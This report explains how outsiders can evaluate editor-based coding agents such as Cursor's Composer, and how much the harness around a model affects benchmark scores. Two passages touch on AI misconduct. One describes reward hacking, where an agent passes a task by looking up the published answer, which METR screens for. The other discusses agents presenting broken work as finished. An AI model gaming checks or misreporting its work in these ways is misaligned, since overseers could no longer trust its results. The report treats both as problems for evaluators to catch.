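# Independent Testing of Coding Agents Built into Editors and Other User Interfaces

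## What an editor-based coding agent is and what an outside test requires

A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to fix a bug, and carries it out in a software project. It searches and edits files, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. Most developers use these agents as finished products, either built into a code editor (the program in which developers read and write code) or offered as desktop apps, command-line tools or websites. The companies that sell them publish scores on standard sets of tasks, but a buyer or safety researcher may want a score from a third-party evaluator, a tester who neither builds nor sells the system.

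Outsiders usually test language models through a model API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model and receive its replies. A script can then run hundreds of tasks overnight. But many coding agents are interface-bound, meaning that their vendors offer them mainly or only through an editor, an app or a website, with no general-purpose model API. To test one, an outsider has to work with software that the vendor designed for a person at a screen.

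Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, is a useful case because its maker trains its own model, Composer, and offers it only within the product. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026, according to the technology site tbreak, and renamed the editor Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). SpaceX's existing terminal tool, also called Grok Build, now runs on Cursor's software (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). In early December, the company's page about Composer still used the old name below a banner announcing the new one, and nearly all published tests so far use the name Cursor.

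### From a typed instruction to a changed file

An editor-based coding agent has four layers: the interface, the harness, the vendor's servers and the model. Suppose a developer opens a project in Cursor's desktop app and asks the agent to fix a failing login test.

The interface takes in the text, along with whatever the developer has chosen on screen: a model, perhaps, or a mode. Cursor's command-line tool, for example, has an agent mode that edits files, a plan mode that asks clarifying questions first, and an ask mode that answers questions and leaves the code alone, as Real Python's *Cursor CLI* explains. ("CLI" stands for command-line interface.)

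The instruction then passes to the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a stopping rule. Many researchers call this a scaffold. The harness adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and relevant material from the project. Cursor says its harness includes an index of the codebase, a search that finds code by meaning, connections to outside tools, hooks (scripts that run at set moments, such as just before a command) and subagents that take on pieces of the work.

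The whole bundle goes over the internet to the vendor's servers, which check the user's account, meter the usage and pass the request to a model. The servers may also choose the model, which is known as routing. Cursor, for example, has an automatic setting that does this for each request. The model runs remotely even when the harness runs on the developer's own computer. In Cursor's documentation, "local" refers only to where the agent's loop runs and where it accesses files.

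The model is the trained neural network. It produces text and tool requests but has no direct access to the project. For the broken login test, it might request a search for every file that mentions logins. The harness carries out the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The tools are ordinary. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through the code of the Grok Build terminal tool in July, before it moved to Cursor's harness, found tools for listing folders, searching and reading files, editing them, running shell commands and applying patches, several ported from rival agents. Eventually the model produces an edit, the harness writes it to disk, and the login test runs again. The harness normally stops when the model replies without requesting another tool.

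While the agent works, the interface shows the developer part of what it is doing. Cursor's October 2025 editor redesign put the status of each agent on the left, the model's reasoning in the middle and the code on the right, according to Every's *Vibe Check* (2025). The interface may also hold a command until the developer approves it.

Evaluators call one attempt by one agent at one task a run. The step-by-step record of messages, visible reasoning, tool requests and results is a transcript, or trajectory. A grader scores the finished run, and may be a set of automated tests, a written rubric or another model acting as judge. Cursor uses "run" more narrowly, for a single submitted prompt, so one run in the evaluator's sense can contain several of Cursor's.

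A test score describes all of these layers at once, according to Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper on the failings of coding benchmarks. They argue that a coding agent "in practice is not a model" but a composite, and that changing the harness alone can move a score by about as much as a new generation of model. Their employer, Tessl, has built its own agent system, so they have some stake in this claim. But the walk through the layers supports it, since the model that fixes the login test receives only what the harness selects.

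### Four ways in for an outsider

How much of this stack a tester can reach depends on what the vendor sells. As of late 2026 there are broadly four routes.

With a model API, the tester writes or picks the harness and can log all text sent to and from the model. tbreak reports that Grok 4.6, a general model from SpaceX's AI unit, is available inside Cursor and Grok Build and through an API, at $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and $6 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, Grok 4.5, was similarly available through Grok Build, Cursor and the developer console, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But an API test leaves out the product, because it runs Grok 4.6 in the tester's harness and Cursor users work in a different one.

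In headless mode, the product's agent runs from a command line or a script, using the vendor's harness but with no window and no person clicking. For example, Anthropic tells developers to run its coding agent, Claude Code, as a subprocess, with one flag that takes the instruction and another that returns the output as structured data. The Grok Build terminal tool has had a headless mode since its beta in May 2026, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. Some vendors also supply a software development kit (SDK), a library that lets a program start the agent and follow its progress.

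A desktop editor that can be used only through its own interface is the hardest case, because a tester has to operate it by hand or write a program that imitates a person typing and clicking. The Grok Build desktop app is the closest current example, but it fits only partly because its agent also runs from scripts. Scripts don't exercise the app's interface, including the new Agents Window, where developers manage their agents' sessions, so a study of how people supervise agents there has to use the window itself. Faisal describes the window as being in open beta.

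Hosted web agents move the harness and the project onto the vendor's machines. Cursor's cloud agents use a copy of the user's code in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that Cursor runs. A user can start one from a browser and close the laptop while it works. With Anthropic's Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness, but the customer may supply the machine where the commands execute. Both companies also let programs start these agents, so hosting does not rule out automation. But the tester can see a hosted workspace only through what the vendor reports.

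One product can include models that testers can access in quite different ways. The Grok Build terminal tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight ones (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). A tester who wants to study one of these models can usually get it directly from its maker. The models a product offers can also change for business reasons. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12, then postponed the cutoff without announcing a new date, so a tester planning a long study of OpenAI models inside the editor cannot count on finishing it.

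### How Composer reaches its users

Composer has no model API that outsiders can use, but it has been scriptable for some time. Reports that mention only the lack of a public API can give the impression that nobody outside the company could test Composer at scale.

Cursor released the first version of Composer in its editor and its command-line tool on the same day in October 2025, as Every noted. When Composer 2 followed in March 2026, VentureBeat called it a "Cursor-native release" and contrasted it with a broadly distributed standalone model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On its *Composer* page in early December 2026, Cursor described Composer 2.5 as available only in Cursor, through the desktop app, the web, the command line and mobile, and invited developers to build their own agents on it with the SDK.

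The SDK matters most to a tester. Cursor introduced it as a way to build agents with "the same runtime, harness, and models" that power the product. With a few lines of code, a tester can choose a model and a folder, submit an instruction and collect the events as they arrive. The agent can work on files on the tester's own computer or in one of Cursor's virtual machines. The documentation, as of August 2026, explicitly describes it as an agent SDK, not a service for sending arbitrary requests to a model. An outsider can give Composer a task and get back finished work, but has no documented way to send it a prompt without going through Cursor's harness.

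Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, used Cursor's command-line tool to test Composer 2.5 on its Coding Agent Index, a composite of three sets of software tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 67 and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 65, both at very high reasoning settings. Composer took an average of 6.7 minutes per task and cost $0.44 in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for the Opus configuration.

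Each of those figures measures a model together with its harness. Composer is especially closely matched to its harness, because Cursor trained it in a simulated one with tools matching those of Cursor's command-line tool. It seems reasonable to read the 63 as a score for what a user of the command-line tool gets. It is less clear whether the score also holds for the desktop app. Cursor says the same agent runs in both, but at least one default depends on how the agent is started. A local agent started through the SDK runs commands without asking for approval, while the command-line tool ordinarily asks first.

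### An ordinary test, step by step

An API-based evaluation by an experienced tester shows roughly how much work a script has to do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, and for those it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between certain success and certain failure, to the agent's results across more than a hundred tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

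METR's staff begin work on a new model by connecting to it and trying to understand how it behaves. If the model is not yet public, they also set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behavior in the API. If it is open-weight, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and stably. They also want the company to retain no data, because many of METR's tasks are private and would lose their value if they leaked.

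METR next chooses a harness using a small development set of tasks, kept separate from the tasks it scores. The candidates include the research harnesses ReAct and Triframe and two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. The staff adjust the harness until the agent no longer fails for spurious reasons. This step, which METR calls elicitation, guards against blaming the model for faults in the harness.

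Testers then run the main test set, with six independent runs per task and about 1,000 in all. In each run, the agent works in the task's environment until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Testers repeat each task because the result of a single attempt can depend on chance. With GPT-5, whose time horizon METR put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

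The runs should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and METR restarts them.

Before treating a finished set of runs as a result, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking, where an agent earns a passing score without doing what the task measures, such as by looking up the published answer. METR's staff, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and settle any score changes before the analysis. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not measure every model. Its log of measurements from March 2025 to May 2026 contains no version of Composer, though METR gives limited capacity as a general reason for gaps, and nothing in the log indicates that the missing API is the cause.

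### What a tester needs

METR's procedure makes demands that are easy to overlook when an API meets most of them by default. An outside test of an editor's agent has to meet the same ones some other way:

- Repeatable input. The tester has to give the agent the same instruction again and again, each time from a fresh start. At 1,000 runs, typing into a window is hardly an option.
- A known version. Development runs, main runs and restarts can stretch over two weeks, and the results only belong together if the model and harness stayed the same throughout.
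- A controlled workspace, with the same starting files, tools and limits for every run, and with private tasks kept private.
- A full record. A reward hack can look like an ordinary pass until someone reads how the agent got there.
- A checkable score. METR favors tasks whose success software can judge automatically, has people review the doubtful runs, and publishes its analysis code and data.
- Permission to publish. METR's policy is to release an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. A tester bound by a vendor's terms may not have that freedom.

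Cursor's SDK clearly meets the first of these needs for Composer and partly meets the need for a record, since it returns a structured history of each run. The other needs depend more on Cursor's servers and terms. One of METR's steps, choosing a harness, is unnecessary with Composer because Cursor has already chosen one.

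## Whether testing the model in another harness is good enough

A tester who can't easily automate an editor can often access the same model through an API and run it in their own harness, but this doesn't test the product's harness.

Whether testing the model in another harness is good enough depends on the claim. When a general-purpose model works alone on coding tasks, moving it from one competent harness to another usually changes its score by a few percentage points, often no more than the difference between two runs of the same test. Using another harness works much less well for testing claims about cost, speed or how an agent fails. It is also risky for a model trained to work in one particular harness.

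Testers who run a model in their own harness and report the share of tasks it solves as an estimate for the product assume that the model would solve about the same share in the product's harness. Ranking several models takes a weaker assumption, that the difference between the two harnesses is about the same for each model. The order stays the same if the product's harness adds five percentage points to every model's score, but it may reverse if the harness adds fifteen points to one model's score and takes three from another's.

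### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same setup rarely solve exactly the same tasks. A tester needs to know how large this variation is before attributing a difference in results to the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026), of Shandong University in China, measured both the variation between identical runs and the difference between harnesses. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command shell. They analyzed the 45 hardest tasks separately from 445 others. To measure the variation between identical runs, they reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed.

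On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks (about six), from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The overall score moves less because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. The agents also edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

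The larger set allows a tighter estimate. Four of the models ran on it, giving twelve comparisons of two harnesses with the same model. In eight of these, the 90% interval for the difference stayed within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 is probably the most useful case for someone replacing a vendor's product, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. On the hard tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 of the other tasks, Claude Code was ahead by about 2 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 4. Liu and Han also tested the older Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the shell, and in a release from a year earlier. In each test, the model scored within one task of its usual score.

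Some pairings of model and harness did behave differently. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Each harness limits the length of a single model response, and the run records suggest that OpenCode's handling of this limit caused the gap. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so a tester who knew only one of these results would have predicted the other wrongly.

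Other work has found similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task accounts for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The harness therefore mattered less than the choice among these three models, but the model's share is small too, so the 0.3% doesn't mean that harnesses never matter. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two harnesses and got the same outcome in both on 87.6% of them. Lewis reports no rerun for that comparison, but the 12.4% disagreement is close to what Liu and Han saw when they reran tasks without changing anything.

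Sample size limits what these comparisons can show. Liu and Han calculate that a paired comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Even a single large run can mislead. On the first pass through the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second pass, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both passes together, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

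### Vendors' harnesses against evaluators' harnesses

METR runs most of its measurements in its own harnesses, and some developers think this understates what the products can do. The 2026 post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in coding agents during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It cites in particular the release of Claude Opus 4.5 alongside a major Claude Code update.

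In February 2026, a METR researcher compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. The researcher also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which is more elaborate. Before each step, Triframe makes one call to the model for advice, several more to propose actions, and others to rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated action.

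METR compared time horizons, the task lengths at which it expects each agent to succeed half the time. To estimate the uncertainty, it used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans toward METR's own harness, but the difference is not statistically significant.

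The researcher also checked whether the token limits had put the products at a disadvantage, since a product might need more tokens than a simple loop. Opus 4.5 was limited to 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 to 16 million, whichever harness they used. A plot of score against tokens used showed Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still improving near its limit, so METR repeated that measurement with a limit of 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

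The researcher also read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did far worse than METR's harness, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs. It looked for such faults only where the products had done much worse, so any bias from this check should have favored the products, but they still did not outperform METR's harness.

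In many runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." The researcher thought the lack of any reply might put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Developers mostly use both products interactively, checking the agent's work as they go. METR has therefore answered the critics on autonomous work, but they may still be right that the products improved what a developer and an agent can do together.

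The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's models. It runs every model on its public dashboard in Terminus-2, a harness with a terminal and no specialized tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares this setup with Codex's command-line tool on 731 coding tasks in several languages. All the models below ran at their highest reasoning setting.

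| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS reports gaps ranging from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 points for GPT-5, but it does not give the underlying scores for GPT-5.

METR also tested GPT-5 in Codex but found no advantage. Both results can hold because the two groups compared Codex with different harnesses. METR picks a harness to suit each model, and it compared Codex with Triframe, which its preliminary measurements suggested suits GPT-5 better than ReAct does. CAIS deliberately gave every model the same plain terminal, without Codex's more sophisticated file-editing tool. The tasks and measures also differ. METR's suite includes machine learning and cybersecurity work, whereas SWE-Bench Pro consists of changes to existing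 software projects, and a statistically insignificant difference in time horizon doesn't rule out a moderate difference in pass rate. Neither group isolated the cause, but the choice of substitute harness seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

The CAIS figures also show how a uniform harness can affect a ranking. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and beat GPT-5.4 by about 6 points. In the two companies' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads 57.7% to 53.4%. The companies' test conditions may differ from each other in more than the harness, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, someone choosing the higher-scoring model would pick a different one depending on which source they used.

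### Poor substitutes

Large gaps tend to appear when the evaluator's harness handicaps the model. One of the largest comes from CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent reproduces the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents under standard conditions, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its own harness, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, reports that the score rose to 78% when Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran the model in Claude Code. Manual regrading raised it to 95%, because the automatic grader had marked several correct answers wrong.

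The team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness could serve all models. It suggested that this assumption may have failed because Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, had started to get in the way. Results for other Claude models don't show which explanation is right. Sonnet 4's score rose from 33% to 47% in Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1's fell from 51% to 42%. The project's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists one run for nearly every entry, and each task is worth about 2.2 points. The drop for Opus 4.1 is therefore four tasks and could easily be chance, but the 36-point rise for Opus 4.5 almost certainly isn't.

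A faulty connection between the harness and the test can distort results even more. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness solved 73.4% of tasks when properly connected to the benchmark, but only 19.1% through a bare-bones connection. A reader who saw only the lower figure might well have blamed the model instead of the connection.

A substitute harness can also distort results by managing the model's context window differently. The window limits how much text the model can read at once, and on a long task the harness decides what to drop. Lewis tested two configurations of a single harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results to make room and intervened when the agent seemed stuck. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the first solved 43 tasks and the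 second solved 72. With about 262,000 tokens, they did almost equally well. Because the configurations differed in several ways, Lewis can't say how much of the gain came from shortening the tool results. A tester who replaces an editor's harness should at least give the model as large a window as the editor does, and should check for runs that ended because the window was full.

The evidence so far suggests that a substitute harness should be used to estimate a product's pass rate only under some conditions. The model should be a general one that its maker also sells outside the product. The tester should try more than one harness on practice tasks and read transcripts for technical failures, as METR does. The tester should also use enough tasks to detect the difference that matters, and rerun at least one configuration. If there is any way to run the product from a script, even a small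 sample run that way would check the substitute better than general arguments about harnesses.

### Opposite results under one average

A model's overall pass rate can be the same in two harnesses and still mislead a buyer about a particular kind of work. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' own harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from several companies. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent SDK and in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK and in deepagents. Each combination attempted the same 80 private tasks twice. Most of the tasks came from software projects at evolutionID, the German company where Arjmandi works, and 19 were recent programming-contest problems.

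On average, the harness made little difference. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (interval −4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are wide, and Arjmandi cautions that they don't establish that the harnesses are equivalent.

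For Opus, the small average came from two larger differences that nearly canceled. On the 61 repository tasks Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind, and on the 19 contest problems it was 23.7 points ahead. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give the overall figure:

(61/80 × −9.0) + (19/80 × 23.7) ≈ −1.25

A different mix of tasks would have produced a different winner. GPT-5.5 did not show this pattern. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses and did about equally well in both on repository tasks.

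Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and the interval for contest tasks runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points, so the pattern needs a planned replication before anyone relies on it. The task set is also unusual because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in an earlier screening of 256, which make up 30% of the final set. Still, the result is a reason to compare harnesses on the kind of work in question, since a substitute that matches an editor on contest puzzles may not match it on a company's old codebase.

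The study also distinguishes between solving a task and finishing the run. Arjmandi's system stopped any run that reached 20 minutes, and the grader then scored whatever changes the agent had made. In 22 of the 81 graded runs that hit this limit, the agent had already produced a passing solution but was still working. With Opus 4.8, the limit stopped 32 of 160 runs in deepagents and only one in Anthropic's harness. The two harnesses had nearly equal pass rates, but a developer waiting for the agent to finish would have noticed this difference.

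### Cost and ways of failing

Users or vendors pay for tokens, and the number an agent uses depends heavily on its harness. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an especially large gap in token use when they ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, while another harness, Goose, used about 28,000.

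That 40-fold ratio is probably too high as an estimate of real cost, though OpenCode may still have been the more expensive of the two. Goose averaged about 18 turns per task, so its total comes to only about 750 tokens per turn. In Liu and Han's measurements, even mini-SWE-agent sent nearly 1,400 tokens with its first request, and later requests grow because each one repeats the conversation so far. Goose's counter probably leaves something out, perhaps the repeated history. Vats and Golev used the counts each harness reported and acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute to the gap.

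For the five models they called through an API, Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its tokens, using one price list per model. The cost gaps between harnesses were smaller here and depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness, Claude Code, cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in results. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 runs and OpenCode passed 36.

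These costs depend on the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every request, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code opens each request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent with about 800. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the conversation grew at each step. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the effect of the harness on token use depended on the model. Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a harness called Pi, but GLM-5.3 needed about the same number in every harness. Testers therefore can't use a fixed conversion factor to work out the cost in an editor from the cost in their own harness.

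Even with full access to a harness, its cost is easy to mismeasure. Arjmandi's original August 2026 manuscript overstated the neutral harness's costs because the logging software counted some tokens twice. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. Some SDKs include cached tokens in their input total, and others list them separately. Arjmandi's software added them again where the total already included them, so it recorded a request with 1,000 input tokens, of which 950 involved the cache, as having 1,950.

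After correction, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8, but the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so either harness could be the cheaper one. The range is this wide because 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without leaving any usage record, the account balance fell by $288 more than the recorded usage explained, and it is not known which harness's runs used that money. With GPT-5.5, deepagents cost an estimated 1.2 times as much per solved task as OpenAI's harness. Only six runs on the OpenAI account lacked records, and the estimate came within 4% of the amount billed. Someone testing an editor whose vendor handles the requests will usually have less to check their estimates against than Arjmandi did.

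The way an agent fails also seems to depend on the harness. Vats and Golev sorted failed runs into types and found similar patterns with both models. Agents in Goose mostly stopped without a solution. Agents in OpenHands, the third harness, more often submitted a wrong answer or ran out of turns, and agents in OpenCode more often ran out of time. Part of this difference is an artifact, because OpenCode had no limit on turns. But agents that submit wrong answers that look finished need different supervision from agents that give up. A safety researcher who wants to know how often an editor's agent presents broken work as complete can't safely infer it from the same model in another harness.

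### Rebuilding the editor's tools

A tester can try to narrow the gap by giving the model the kind of tools an editor would. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing software.) Its harness connects to any model with an API and provides 17 tools, including tools for searching the codebase, reading and editing files, running terminal commands and, for some web projects, sending requests to the application or querying its database.

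The researchers, at the company AfterQuery, wrote 80 tasks across eight unpublished software projects, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks include fixing bugs, adding features and improving performance, in languages such as Python, Java and C++. Each run starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, and ends when the agent finishes or reaches 100 steps. The harness logs every tool request and edit, and automated tests then score the result.

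Fifteen models attempted each task five times, for 6,000 runs in all. GPT-5.2 solved 95% of tasks at least once in five attempts. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 87.5%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.2. The choice of measure matters even more for weaker models such as DeepSeek V3.2, which solved 31% on the first attempt and 71% within five. A developer in an editor would probably notice the first-attempt rate more.

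IDE-Bench is closer to an editor than a bare terminal is, and it would let a tester study how models use search and editing tools at a scale few people could manage by hand. But it reproduces only the general form of the tools. It leaves out Cursor's own instructions, project index, routing and handling of long conversations, and the developer who approves commands and corrects the agent partway through. It also adds requirements, such as an explanation with every tool request, that may change how a model works.

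Mateega and colleagues compared the models with one another but did not run the same tasks in Cursor or Windsurf, so it is unclear how closely IDE-Bench scores track the scores that the real editors would get. It is also unclear whether the findings about behavior would carry over. For example, in 63% of failed runs the agent started editing before it had looked at enough of the code, which may be a habit of the models or may partly reflect this harness and its prompt. Running a sample of the 80 tasks through Cursor's command-line tool, with a model that is also available through an API, would help show how much the harness matters.

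### Models that exist only inside the product

All of these methods need a model that the tester can run in another harness. Composer is not available outside Cursor, so a tester can't run it in ReAct, Terminus-2 or IDE-Bench, and can't measure how much Cursor's harness improves or worsens its performance.

The open-weight Moonshot model on which Cursor built Composer 2.5 may not be a reasonable stand-in, because it lacks the training that Cursor added. Cursor did part of that training in a simulated version of its own harness, and some evidence suggests that this kind of training makes a model dependent on the harness's tools. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without that training varied far less. Nobody outside Cursor can check whether Composer is similarly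 dependent on its harness.

A tester can still keep the harness fixed and change the model. Running Composer and Grok 4.6 on the same tasks through Cursor would show which does better there. Also running Grok 4.6 in an outside harness would show how much Cursor's software affects that model's results. The second finding may not hold for Composer, because a harness that improves one model's results can worsen another's.

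Published tests that include Cursor don't yet make this comparison carefully. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole software projects from scratch. It covers 18 combinations of models with Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor, but it has only 17 tasks and reports one run per combination. Four of its models appear in two harnesses, but *Zero2Repo* warns against treating those pairs as a controlled comparison. The Artificial Analysis score for Composer 2.5 doesn't separate the model from the harness either. Any further test of Composer requires getting the tasks into Cursor and running enough of them there.

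## Entering tasks through the interface and running enough of them

Testers can give an interface-bound agent a task in five ways: by typing it into the window, writing a script that operates the window, running the product in headless mode, calling the vendor's SDK, or connecting through an open protocol that links agents to editors. Typing is closest to what customers do, but it takes so much labor that testers can rarely complete enough runs to tell similar products apart. Headless mode, SDKs and the protocol mostly remove that limit, though they can change how the agent handles approvals, questions and settings.

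### Typing tasks by hand

For each manual run, a tester restores the project, opens a new conversation, chooses the model, pastes in the instruction and waits. The run includes everything a customer would see. The tester can also handle interruptions, such as a pop-up, an expired sign-in, a button that has moved or a request to approve a command.

Interruptions can take longer than typing in the task. Symflower's *How well can coding agents be installed with a good cheap model*, from March 2025, describes a trial in which nine agents had to translate a one-function program from Go to Rust, then write and run a test for it. Setting up some of the tools took up to an hour of troubleshooting. Cursor had no command-line version at the time, and its agent would not run until the testers created an account. Another agent, gptme, stopped after every step, so the testers kept typing "continue."

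A February 2026 test by the research firm AIMultiple used both manual and automated task entry. According to Dogan's *AI Coding Benchmark*, a script ran the command-line agents by resetting the workspace, supplying the task as a file, launching the agent and enforcing a time limit. For editors, someone had to submit each of the 10 tasks by hand. The agent then worked without hints, and the same kind of automated tests scored the result. The editors asked for confirmation more often, so their run times would have depended partly on how quickly the tester clicked. AIMultiple did not publish those times.

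### Building web apps in three editors

*Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (Marceca, Rossi and Mariani, 2026) compared GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf on five web applications: a note manager, a login module, a file-hosting service, a real-time chat and a task queue. Each editor built each application from scratch three times, using Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The researchers gave the editor one full prompt, which specified the programming tools, the folder layout and the format of requests to the server but left much of the design open. They then installed the application, clicked through it in a browser, and ran scripts against its server. They also restarted it to see whether saved data survived, ran the tests the agent had written, and inspected the folders. If anything failed, they sent a corrective prompt listing every error and the expected behavior, then checked again. They allowed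 up to 10 rounds of correction.

Every application eventually passed. Copilot needed an average of 1.1 corrective prompts per project, and Cursor and Windsurf each needed about 1.7. Copilot averaged 1.7 errors per project, Windsurf 1.9 and Cursor 2.9. About half of all errors were in the tests that the agents wrote. Cursor was the fastest, at about 6.5 minutes of agent time per project, compared with nearly 10 for Copilot and 14 for Windsurf.

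The ranking by errors depends heavily on one application, the note manager, where Cursor made 19 of its 43 errors. Without it, Windsurf averages 1.5 errors, Copilot 1.6 and Cursor 2.0, which puts Windsurf first instead of Copilot. People also wrote the corrective prompts, so the finished applications are the joint work of an editor and a careful tester, and the 100% eventual success rate is weak evidence of what the agents do alone.

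The study also shows how far manual testing can lag behind the products. The first runs date from April 2025, and the paper appears in the proceedings of an October 2026 conference. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the experiments were under way, and in January 2026 the researchers repeated the note manager project with it. Errors per project fell from 2.0 to zero in Copilot, from 3.7 to zero in Windsurf and from 6.3 to 2.0 in Cursor. The editors had also changed, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement. The main results therefore describe a combination of model and editor that customers had largely stopped using before the paper was published.

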